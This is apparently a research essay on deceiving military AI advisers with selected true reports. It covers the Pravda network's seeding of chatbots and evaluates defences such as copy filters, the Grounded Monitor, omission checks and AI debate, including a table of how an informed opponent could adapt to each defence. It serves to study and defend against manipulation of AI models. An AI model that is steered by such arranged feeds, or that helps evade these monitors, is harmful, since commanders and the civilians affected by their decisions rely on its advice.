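On a Sunday in May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about two experimental cancer drugs from EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. The drugs had shrunk large tumours in mice. EntreMed's shares had traded at $12 the Friday before. The next day, they reached $85 and closed at $51.81, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*.

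The findings were more than five months old. The journal Nature had published them in November 1997, and the New York Times had covered them then in a less prominent article. EntreMed's shares rose 28 per cent at the time, to $15.25, but had lost all of that gain by May. The first publication added about $3 to the price, and the front-page article added about $40. The company's chief financial officer told the Los Angeles Times that the second rise came from wider awareness of the research, not from new results.

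EntreMed is a better example of truth-only manipulation than United, although no one was manipulating investors. The story reported a real result with its correct date and made it more prominent. Prominence was not the only change, because a newly written article also has its own tone and emphasis. But the story contained nothing false to correct, and EntreMed's shares still closed above $30 in the three weeks that followed, whereas United's shares recovered most of their loss within two hours.

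If nothing relevant happened between November and May, at least one of the two prices was wrong. Investors may have been right in May and simply missed the news in November.

Readers' beliefs probably changed less than the two episodes suggest, because a trader who doubts a story may still act on it if he expects others to believe it. A commander, by contrast, gains nothing by guessing how other commanders will interpret the barges. The readers in both episodes were also people and trading programs, not language models.

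### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The closest observed attempt to steer language models at scale comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. According to figures reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the network has about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Few people read them, and the site that The Decoder checked had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only reposts material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

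A Moscow-based "news" network publishes a huge amount that hardly anyone reads, which suggests that its intended audience is software. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, quotes his remark. Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time.

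A second audit, six weeks later, found a much smaller effect. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to back up a false claim.

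The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. It attributes the citations to data voids, topics that reputable sources hardly cover. All 34 citations were in answers to ten narrow questions, five of them NewsGuard's. The 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims contained none.

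The second audit is more transparent, but it is small. Asking one question 32 times reveals little about other questions, so the 5 per cent figure is effectively based on 13 questions, and a different 13 might have produced a noticeably different figure. The higher figure has been repeated elsewhere but has not gained independent support. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a new language model, repeats it with NewsGuard as the source. The model's developers were worried enough to remove the network's sites from their training data.

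The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. If a chatbot cites a Pravda site because nobody else has written about a topic, it still matters who filled the gap. The study acknowledges that someone may create a data void artificially. Ordinary users may seldom ask questions narrow enough to fall into one, but staff officers routinely do. For example, very few reputable outlets will have written about berth closures in an opponent's southern port.

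Of the 30 chatbot answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, about two-thirds included some warning. The rest presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports". A commander who read one of those answers would see a disagreement between sources and might not realise that one of the sources existed mainly to create that disagreement.

These audits are only indirect evidence about selected true information, because both tested false claims. A false claim can contradict what a model learned in training or what other documents contain, and a debunking article may already exist. None of this applies to an accurate report of barges in the north. But a false claim can state the desired conclusion outright, while a true one has to suggest it. In the *MisleadQA* experiment, false statements misled models more than twice as often as true but inapplicable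 ones did. True reports could therefore succeed more or less often than the audits' rates suggest.

Both audits tested chatbots from early 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models. The audits also could not distinguish what a model had learned in training from what it had just found on the web. Removing known sites from the training data would help a defender with material learned in training, but not with material found on the web.

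### The strike at Minab

During the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

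Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

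No one is known to have practiced deception in this case. If the officials are right about the intelligence, people acted on information that may once have been correct but no longer was. The receiver in the missile-battery model makes the same mistake. The warnings also suggest that better information existed and did not change the decision.

The public reports don't establish what the AI contributed. People working from an out-of-date paper file could have chosen the same target, and two of the three reported causes, the ignored warnings and the over-reliance, concern how people behaved around the system. Minab is therefore evidence that a modern targeting process can fail to catch outdated information before a strike, but not yet that an AI adviser made this more likely.

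### What soldiers and analysts expect

Soldiers and analysts are writing a great deal about deceiving military AI, but they have observed little of it so far. Édouard Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, is one of the few to describe an actual deception, in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, he recounts, a drone's camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner, so the call had revealed who held the position.

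From this he argues that deceivers should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the commander. He says that he saw people react, but that the effect on automated classifiers is something he proposes and has not shown. He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

Maurin's other main example is Russia's use of unarmed drones that look like armed ones on radar. According to media accounts, they made up half of some swarms. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. This is good evidence that decoys can use up a defender's stock of missiles. But a decoy drone is a false item, unlike a real barge, which a classifier can't learn to recognise as fake. Maurin expects a classifier trained on confirmed examples to learn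 to recognise decoy drones.

The most prominent warning came from Admiral Frank Bradley, the commander of US special operations forces. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported it in August. According to a summary on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bradley said that pranksters using AI had targeted even his own headquarters. He also warned that hostile AI agents might one day get into military databases and quietly alter them, which is a forecast rather than an observation. Both concern fabricated or altered data.

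Selected true information could also contribute to escalation, though the argument is theoretical. A ministry that made the naive reader's mistake with the ten indicators might mobilise in response to an exercise, and the other side might interpret that mobilisation as preparation for an attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list unintended escalation among the risks of AI decision aids, even when a human formally remains in control.

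General distrust could also make a crisis more dangerous. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, predicted a "more jittery world" in which states know that their opponents may be hiding something but can't tell what. Even honest attempts at openness would then look suspicious. Geist and Blumenthal also expected more vigilance and more exhaustion from constant readiness. This is plausible, but distrust could also make a commander wait for confirmation before firing, and neither effect has been measured.

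Bresnick and Probasco warn that data corruption could also have profound consequences for civilian uses of data. Corruption normally means changing records, which a defender may be able to detect by comparing them with a protected copy. In the two-port case, the records would match the copy. The concern about civilian data still applies, because the northern barges mislead the commander through local newspapers and a fishing bulletin, which fishermen and shipping firms also read.

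### The case that deception is getting harder

Many officers have believed that better sensors and faster computers will leave an opponent nowhere to hide. Geist and Blumenthal trace this view to the 1990s and quote the American admiral Bill Owens, who predicted that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". They disagree with this view, but it deserves serious consideration.

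The best support for this view is a simple calculation. Suppose the opponent has an 80 per cent chance of hiding its southern preparations from any one sensor. If the sensors are independent, its chance of hiding from all of them is about 11 per cent with ten sensors and about 1 per cent with twenty. AI makes it practical to read all twenty. According to InternetUA, Bradley credited AI analysis with helping to rescue the pilot of a downed F-15 in April 2026. The InternetUA account describes systems that merge thousands of sources into one picture and update it almost every minute.

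Geist and Blumenthal reply that the deceiver knows its own forces completely and can rehearse against them, while the other side must work from noisy and incomplete data. Programs that merge data from many sensors also rely on approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers and which an opponent might learn to exploit. They suggest that AI could help plan deceptions that mix decoys, fake signals and "careful arrangements of genuine hardware". Only the last is truth-only manipulation. They wrote in 2019, before armed forces had language models, and were predicting where the technology was heading, with little evidence from combat.

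Both sides agree that sensors have made the battlefield transparent. Maurin thinks armies must therefore deceive, because hiding no longer protects troops on the move. The two sides still disagree about whether a commander who sees more will also understand more. In 1941, for example, more sensors would only have shown Stalin the troops he already knew were on his border.

Wider sensing probably works best against concealment and fakes. A canvas landing craft has to look real on radar, on a thermal camera and to a fisherman with a telephone all at once, whereas a real one already does. An opponent who faces better sensors therefore has more reason to mislead with real movements, but those movements also have to be larger. If the commander can count every barge on the coast, a handful in the north won't look like an invasion, and the opponent can't use any additional barge it sends there for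 the landing in the south.

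## Defences tested on language models

Reports of the northern barges would pass three familiar checks that operators can run on an AI adviser's feed. Fact-checking establishes that the reported events happened. Authentication of origin, for example by digital signature, establishes who issued a report and that nobody has altered it since. Detection of synthetic media establishes that a photograph or video shows a real scene. These checks are worth keeping because they force an opponent to move real barges instead of forging pictures of them, but they can't establish whether a landing will follow.

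Other defences examine how the reports relate to one another and to the conclusion. Most of the Liverpool group's targets were still accepted under two obvious defences, voting and review by a second model. Filters that demote persuasive or optimised text would probably let a plain report of the barges through.

### Showing one report per chain of copies

The most direct way to stop copies from persuading a model is to remove them before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues built a filter that links copies into chains and shows the model only the earliest report in each chain. They tested it by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. In most tests, a false claim appeared in one original article and ten copies. The table shows the percentage of claims that two small models accepted.

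| How the claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, in rewrites by a language model | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two outlets that coordinate without copying | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True claims | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

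The first row overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers had found those reprints with the same text comparison that the filter uses. The rows for rewrites do not have this problem. The last row shows that the filter also lowered Llama's acceptance of true claims by ten points, because repetition had been persuading it of those as well.

Text comparison alone caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. The filter therefore has a second test, which compares the names, dates, figures and quotations in two similar reports. If fewer than 40 per cent of these details in the later report are new, the filter treats that report as a copy. This test caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised only 11 of 63 pairs in which two newsrooms had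 worked from the same source, because journalists who rework an agency story or a press release usually add names and figures.

Even with a good filter, a rule such as "believe anything that two sources report" would be a poor substitute for a model's judgement. If each of ten copies of a report has an 8 per cent chance of getting past the filter, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will look like a second source. The opponent can raise that chance by sending more copies.

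The filter has a different limit in the barge example. It may reduce twenty newspaper rewrites of one convoy story to a few reports, but it would keep all forty residents' videos, because each resident really did see the barges. The videos independently confirm that the convoy exists, which nobody disputes, but together they give only one clue about where the landing will come. Metales and colleagues deliberately avoided grouping reports by event, because that would merge independent confirmations with copies. Once the event is certain, however, grouping by event may be better for judging the opponent's intentions.

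### Telling the model where reports came from

An operator can label copies instead of deleting them. In the same study, the researchers added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. In another version, they gave the model a table of each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction. The figures below are the percentages of false claims about invented people that each model accepted after three reprints.

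| Model | No label | One-source note | Table of origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 71 | 74 | 42 |
| phi4 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 79 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 0 | 1 |

The note made no significant difference to the two small models. Flash partly followed it, more closely when there were ten reprints, in which case it accepted 20 per cent of the claims. Pro went too far and rejected every claim, including the true ones. It had accepted 64 per cent of claims after a single unlabelled report, so it should have stayed near that level if it was counting three reprints as one report. When it could answer "unsure", it did so every time, which is a more reasonable response to one unverified report.

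Metales and colleagues conclude that Pro treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. When they wrongly told Pro that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 100 to 36 per cent. If the adviser's software mistook the southern tender and berth notice for versions of one announcement, a model like Pro might discount both. The opposite mistake did less harm, since a false note calling the reprints independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

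### Counting each source once

A related defence is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on their cases with six reports from two sources, telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases where the reports had independent errors, and their answers became worse. The average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Both models had been almost exactly right without the instruction, so the increase corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

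This is because three reports from one source are not always copies of one another. In the earlier example of three "yes" reports, a model that counts the source once stays 65 per cent confident, even when the reports' errors are independent and 86 per cent would be justified. The two models' losses therefore shrank as the reports became more alike, and disappeared when the reports were identical.

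The same instruction helped some weaker models. Claude Haiku 5.5 gives repeated reports too much weight, so the instruction reduced its squared error by 0.030 when the reports were pure copies, but raised it by about the same amount when their errors were independent. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule's answer in only 165 of the 744 cases with independent errors, yet its squared error fell by 0.014, so a test that only checked whether a model obeyed would have ranked these models in the wrong order. Luna's error fell because its unaided answers had stayed too close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved them part of the way towards the right ones.

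Taking the majority view of a source's three reports, instead of the earliest report, is a less wasteful way to count the source once. It would have raised the error by 0.019 in the independent case. A more careful note told the models that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. This note never raised a model's squared error by more than 0.0002, but it reduced the error by less than 0.002 on average at every level of dependence.

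An operator can test whether such an instruction helps by asking the adviser past questions with known outcomes, with and without the instruction, and comparing the errors. In the case of the two ports, the instruction would be sensible if the adviser had twenty versions of the same agency story, but harmful if the "one source" were a reconnaissance unit that had reported on three different beaches.

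### Checking whether any report supports the conclusion

Hu and colleagues built the Grounded Monitor to defend against their own attack. It looks for a missing link between the reports and the conclusion. The monitor must be given the claim to check, and it works in four steps.

First, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the tests) labels each post as grounding the claim, abductive, undermining the claim, or irrelevant to it. A post grounds the claim if the claim must be true when the post is accurate. It is abductive if it makes the claim plausible without establishing it. In the researchers' example, the claim is that an airport has closed. An official closure notice grounds that claim, while reports of delays and stranded passengers are abductive.

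Second, the monitor measures how strongly the feed as a whole promotes the claim. With g grounding, a abductive and u undermining posts among n posts, the score is

(g + a − u) / (n/2, rounded up)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Third, the monitor sets the abductive posts aside and checks whether any grounding post remains. Fourth, it raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no grounding post remains. The adviser then sees the whole feed together with a warning that the posts are consistent with the claim but do not establish it. It can also answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false".

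The alarm went off for 144 of 158 attack feeds (91.1 per cent). For comparison, the researchers checked 158 feeds of ordinary true reports of the same events, in chronological order, against the same claims. The alarm went off for 7 of these (4.4 per cent).

That low false-alarm rate applies to feeds that nobody had arranged to support a claim. A harder comparison used 80 feeds that the same production team had written to promote claims from reports labelled true. Only 38.8 per cent of these contained a grounding post, and they promoted their claims about as strongly as the attack feeds did, with average scores of 0.89 and 0.90. The monitor would therefore presumably raise an alarm for most of the remaining 61 per cent. It is good at distinguishing feeds that argue for a claim from loose collections of reports, but much worse at detecting whether the argument is misleading or sound.

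Much of the gain in accuracy could come from a greater reluctance to accept any claim. Four open-weight models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and scored a point for accepting a true claim or not accepting a rumour. The warning and the "uncertain" option together raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points in feeds with real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points in new feeds with fictional names. But a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66.4 per cent, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3 and 76.8 per cent on the fictional feeds, and each scored lower on the real ones. The warning also told the models to prefer "uncertain" over "true" for claims with only abductive support, and the experiment did not test the "uncertain" option without the warning.

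In the two-port case, nine reports about northern barges would be abductive for a northern landing, and the closed southern berth would undermine it. The score is (0 + 9 − 1)/5 = 1.6, which the monitor caps at 1, and no report grounds the claim, so the alarm correctly goes off. But if an analyst collected the bridging tender, the berth notice and the hospital's announcement, and asked about a landing in the south, all three would be abductive, the score would again be 1, and the alarm would go off again.

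For questions about intentions, the monitor is therefore useful mainly as a reminder that the answer is an inference. It can't show which inference is better. Hu and colleagues suggest extending it to conclusions that several posts establish together, such as an aircraft's rapid descent, which follows from altitude readings at different times. Even then, it usually couldn't confirm which port an opponent will choose, because the opponent's preparations are only evidence of what it will do.

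### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) provided the clearest early evidence that language models overlook omissions. It gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The score combined the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71 per cent with reasoning switched on, and GPT-4.1 scored 49 per cent.

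The models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter text into the poems, three models scored nearly 99.5 per cent. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance on the missing lines by 35.7 per cent on average. The researchers suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate one piece of text to another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

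These models are old by now, and a defender with a complete copy of the feed doesn't need a language model to find missing lines, because an ordinary file-comparison program would find them all. Omissions are harder to check in a summary, which leaves things out on purpose and rewords the rest.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied that case in medicine, where AI systems draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. A second model, the judge, checks the note against the transcript for errors. The researchers built 495 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, one note omitted a fact that the transcript established. In the other 202, one note contained an added or altered fact.

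Across eight designs, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50 to 63 per cent, where 50 is chance. The results were worse when a judge saw only one note, as it does in practice. The judge best at comparing pairs flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the complete ones. Asking eight times, rewording the question and using software to optimise the prompt did not make the judges usable.

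Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of closed ones. In their pipeline, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by seriousness. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline found 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure and gave it more room to reason found 36.9 per cent, wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent, and cost about a tenth as much to run on a single note.

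The list has to be selective. A cruder version checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7 per cent of the complete notes, because even a good note leaves some facts out. Both of the better methods also failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, if the examination section omits a finding that the conclusion mentions, the check finds the fact and passes the note.

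If 20 of an adviser's next 100 summaries omit something important, then at the single prompt's rates the adviser would flag about seven of those 20 and five of the 80 sound summaries. More than half of its flags would be right, but 13 flawed summaries would reach the commander unflagged.

The closest match in the two-port case is the step from the ten retrieved documents to the summary. A list of facts from those documents could reveal that the summary left out the tender, but only if the tender is among the ten. If it ranked eleventh or never entered the store, the list would omit it too.

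Noticing a deletion requires a fuller version to compare with, and knowing what should have been reported depends on expectations from outside the feed, such as the ten indicators of an attack. A model given that list could check the feed against it and find that three indicators are covered and seven are missing. The check would not reveal whether the seven were negative, whether the opponent was hiding them or whether nobody had looked, and the right estimate depends on which is true. Someone who understands the opponent has to write the list and interpret the gaps.

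### Removing the effect of order

Document order is an easier problem, because shuffling the documents clearly should not change the answer. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to achieve this. Decision models choose quickly from a list of options, for example to decide where to send a document. On difficult knowledge questions, ten existing models lost between 13.5 and 64.2 per cent of their average accuracy when they had to be right in every order tested.

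The researchers then applied different remedies to one small model. The table shows its average accuracy over seven datasets and how many percentage points it lost when an answer counted only if it was right in every order tested.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Processing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9 | 10.4 | 1 pass |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 | 2 passes |
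| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 8 passes |
| Shortlist the options, then average over rotations | 68.5 | 0 | 14 to 32 times the text |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8 | 0 | 1 pass |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9 | 0 | 1 pass |

Averaging over different orders reduces the effect of order, but each further reduction takes more computation. It also works less well for long lists, because even ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders. With tree attention, the model processes each option together with the question but separately from the other options, as though every option came first. It combines them only at the end, so their order cannot affect the result. Training with tree attention took about 20 per cent longer per step.

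Liu and colleagues varied the order of possible answers, not of evidence. The difference matters for an AI adviser because possible answers compete with one another, while documents often have to be read together. A model that reads each report separately might find it harder to notice that two of them describe the same convoy. Averaging over several orders of the documents avoids this risk and needs no access to the model's internals. With either method, each document should carry its date, because the order of events matters. The gain would be small for models such as GPT-6 Sol, whose choices hardly depended on text order in the earlier experiments.

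### Recording each change of belief

The remaining defence makes an error easier to find after it happens. Hu and colleagues propose that systems that pass summaries to one another should record which reports support a conclusion and which connections a model has added. If a premise later proves wrong, a reviewer can trace every conclusion that depends on it. The Grounded Monitor does a simple version of this when it labels some posts as assumptions and withdraws them.

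A fuller record would list each piece of evidence, its estimated probability under each hypothesis, and the resulting change in the answer. The figures below for the two ports are invented, with the two southern clues treated as independent.

| Evidence | Probability if the landing is in the north | Probability if it is in the south | Chance of a northern landing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 50% |
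| One convoy in the north (60 reports) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Southern berth closed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Tender for bridging equipment | 0.3 | 0.5 | 26% |

The 0.6 in the second row allows for staging. If a reviewer changes it to 0.1, the figure without staging, the final answer rises from 26 to 68 per cent. The record therefore shows that the recommendation depends on one judgement about the opponent, which readers could easily miss in a paragraph of fluent prose. It also shows that sixty reports are counted as one event.

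Such a record is useful only if the software calculates the answer from it. A model's written explanation of its answer is not a substitute, because Hu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such explanations can rationalise an answer that something else has biased. None of the experiments here measured whether reviewers catch more errors with such a record. The record also omits any document that never arrived.

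### The defences compared

None of these tests measured protection against manipulation through timing. A copy filter that keeps only the earliest report could make such manipulation more effective by discarding a later version that contains a correction. The effects of combining the defences are also unknown. The gains below come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

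| Defence | Lever it addresses | Measured gain | Cost | How an informed opponent could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report per chain of copies | Repetition | phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from 57 to 9% for reprints and from 67 to 14% for rewrites | 2 to 10 points fewer true claims accepted | Stage real events that many people report separately |
| Provenance note | Repetition | Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims fell from 76 to 0%; no significant change in two small models | Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected true claims too | Use outlets with no visible common origin |
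| Instruction to count each source once | Repetition | Claude Haiku 5.5's squared error fell by 0.030 for pure copies | Squared error rose by 0.044 in two leading models when errors were independent | Spread the reports over several real sources |
| Grounded Monitor | Selection and placement | Alarms on 91.1% of attack feeds; accuracy up by 5.6 to 29.0 points | One model call per report; probable alarms on many sound inferences | Mix a few suggestive reports with many neutral ones |
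| Listing facts, then checking each | Selection, within the summary | Found 25 to 37% of notes with omissions | False alarms on 3 to 6% of complete notes | Keep the facts out of the documents altogether |
| Averaging over eight orders | Placement | Loss from reordering fell from 10.4 to 3.5 points | Eight passes | Influence which reports arrive, not their order |
| Tree attention | Placement | Loss from reordering fell to zero | Retraining, or 1.1 points of accuracy | Influence which reports arrive, not their order |
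| Recorded belief updates | All four, on later review | Not measured | Reviewers' time | Stage events to which the record gives too much weight |

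## Defences in collection and command

Checks inside an AI adviser can work only on the documents that reach it. The defender can also choose for itself what to observe.

In the earlier exercise, the opponent shows the ministry only the three positive indicators out of ten, so a naive reader puts the probability of attack at 0.67 instead of 0.04. Suppose the ministry picks five of the ten at random, sends its own people to check them, and finds one positive. The positive doubles the odds, and each of the four negatives multiplies them by 0.57. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.053, a probability of about 0.05, which doesn't depend on what the opponent chose to show.

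Luck does play a part, however. The table gives the possible draws when three of the ten indicators are positive.

| Positives among the five | Chance of this draw | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.40 |

One draw in twelve would therefore raise a false alarm, but the opponent can't cause one deliberately. The method also helps in the more dangerous case, where an attack is coming, six indicators are positive and the opponent shows only the four negatives. The most likely draw then has three positives and gives an estimate of 0.40, compared with the naive reader's 0.03.

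The ministry has to keep its sample separate from the opponent's reports. If its AI adviser pools the five sampled results with the two reported positives that the sample missed, it will count three positives and four negatives and arrive at 0.18. A sceptical reader who allowed for how the opponent picked its reports would stay below 0.1.

The method works only if the opponent cannot foresee the draw. It can easily prepare for a reconnaissance flight at seven every morning or a satellite on a known orbit. The indicators must also be expensive to stage, because an opponent that doesn't know which five the ministry will check still has to stage only two, on average, to change one result. Fuel stocks are therefore better indicators than lit office windows.

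In the two-port case, the commander could toss a coin each night to decide which port a drone visits. The drone would find the northern barges, because they are there, but the chance that it would never visit the south in four nights is only one in sixteen.

A staff can also direct its collection towards a particular suspicion. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a hypothetical operations centre where a model flags an odd spread of armoured vehicles. The soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. This wastes less effort than collecting at random, but it tests only the explanations that the soldiers have thought of, and an opponent who knows what they will look for can supply it. A sensible compromise is to direct most flights and assign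 the rest at random. The case for random collection rests on arithmetic, since none of the experiments described so far let the receiver collect its own sample.

### Opposed advocates

A defender who cannot collect more evidence can have someone argue the other side. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties with verifiable information is generally not enough to bring out everything relevant if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. The decision-maker needs less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

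In the exercise, an advocate for alarm would show the three positives and an advocate for calm the seven negatives. Even a naive reader would then arrive at 0.04. But if each advocate may show only three items, the reader sees three positives and three negatives and arrives at 0.27. The reader would see the same split if an attack were coming and six indicators were positive. Limiting both sides to the same number of items hides how much evidence each has, so the judge should also ask for the totals.

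An opponent won't argue against the conclusion it wants the defender to reach, so the defender has to supply advocates for both sides. Two AI models could search the same store of information, one arguing that the landing will be in the north and the other that it will be in the south. The model arguing for the south might find the bridging tender even if the ordinary ranking had put it eleventh, but it couldn't find anything that nobody had collected.

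*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI advocates could read. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those quotations. An advocate for a wrong answer therefore had to build its case around genuine passages, although its own commentary could be false. Lone advocates argued for the wrong answer half the time.

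| Judge | No advocate | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers picked the most persuasive of several drafts, model judges became less accurate with a lone advocate and more accurate with two. The people who still chose wrongly after a debate had most often heard a weak case for the right answer, usually because its advocate had picked poor quotations. The benefit of a second advocate therefore depends on how well it selects evidence. With a lone advocate, judges who chose wrongly had usually failed to draw out the key passages. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar finding from an earlier study, in which the lone advocate caused many human errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

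Later experiments without a hidden text have had weaker results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known science, both before and after hearing from Claude Opus 4.5. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, much like a commander with a mistaken theory.

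| Judge | Accuracy before and after one advocate | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 85% → 90% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 86% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | 92% → 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 93% → 96% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: the improvements after a debate for people and for GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline after hearing one advocate. The 16-point gain for people is also less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower than the other group. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could be chance, since the published percentages fit groups of only about 92 and 80 people.

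*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a judge can check a computer program more easily than a claim about an opponent's intentions. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

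A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show in a mathematical model that an advocate can win honestly while choosing which correct claims to present, and how to present them, to influence what the judge learns about those other questions. For example, a debate about the two ports might identify the right one but leave the commander with a wrong idea of how large the landing will be.

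### Looking for what does not fit

In their counterdeception doctrine, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff first want analysts to know how the opponent has deceived before and how its forces normally behave, so that they can notice departures from the pattern. If analysts suspect a deception, a working group plays the opponent's part and works out what the opponent wants the commander to do, what story would bring that about and which channels would carry the story. Collectors then look for evidence to confirm or refute this reconstruction.

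This approach is useful against truth-only manipulation because it doesn't depend on finding a false item. A real landing in the north would need more than barges, such as a hospital prepared for casualties. Suppose that reconnaissance would find such a hospital near the northern barges with probability 0.8 if the landing is coming there, and 0.1 if it is coming in the south. Finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, which would lower the sceptical commander's estimate for the north from 60 to 25 per cent without anyone disputing the photographs.

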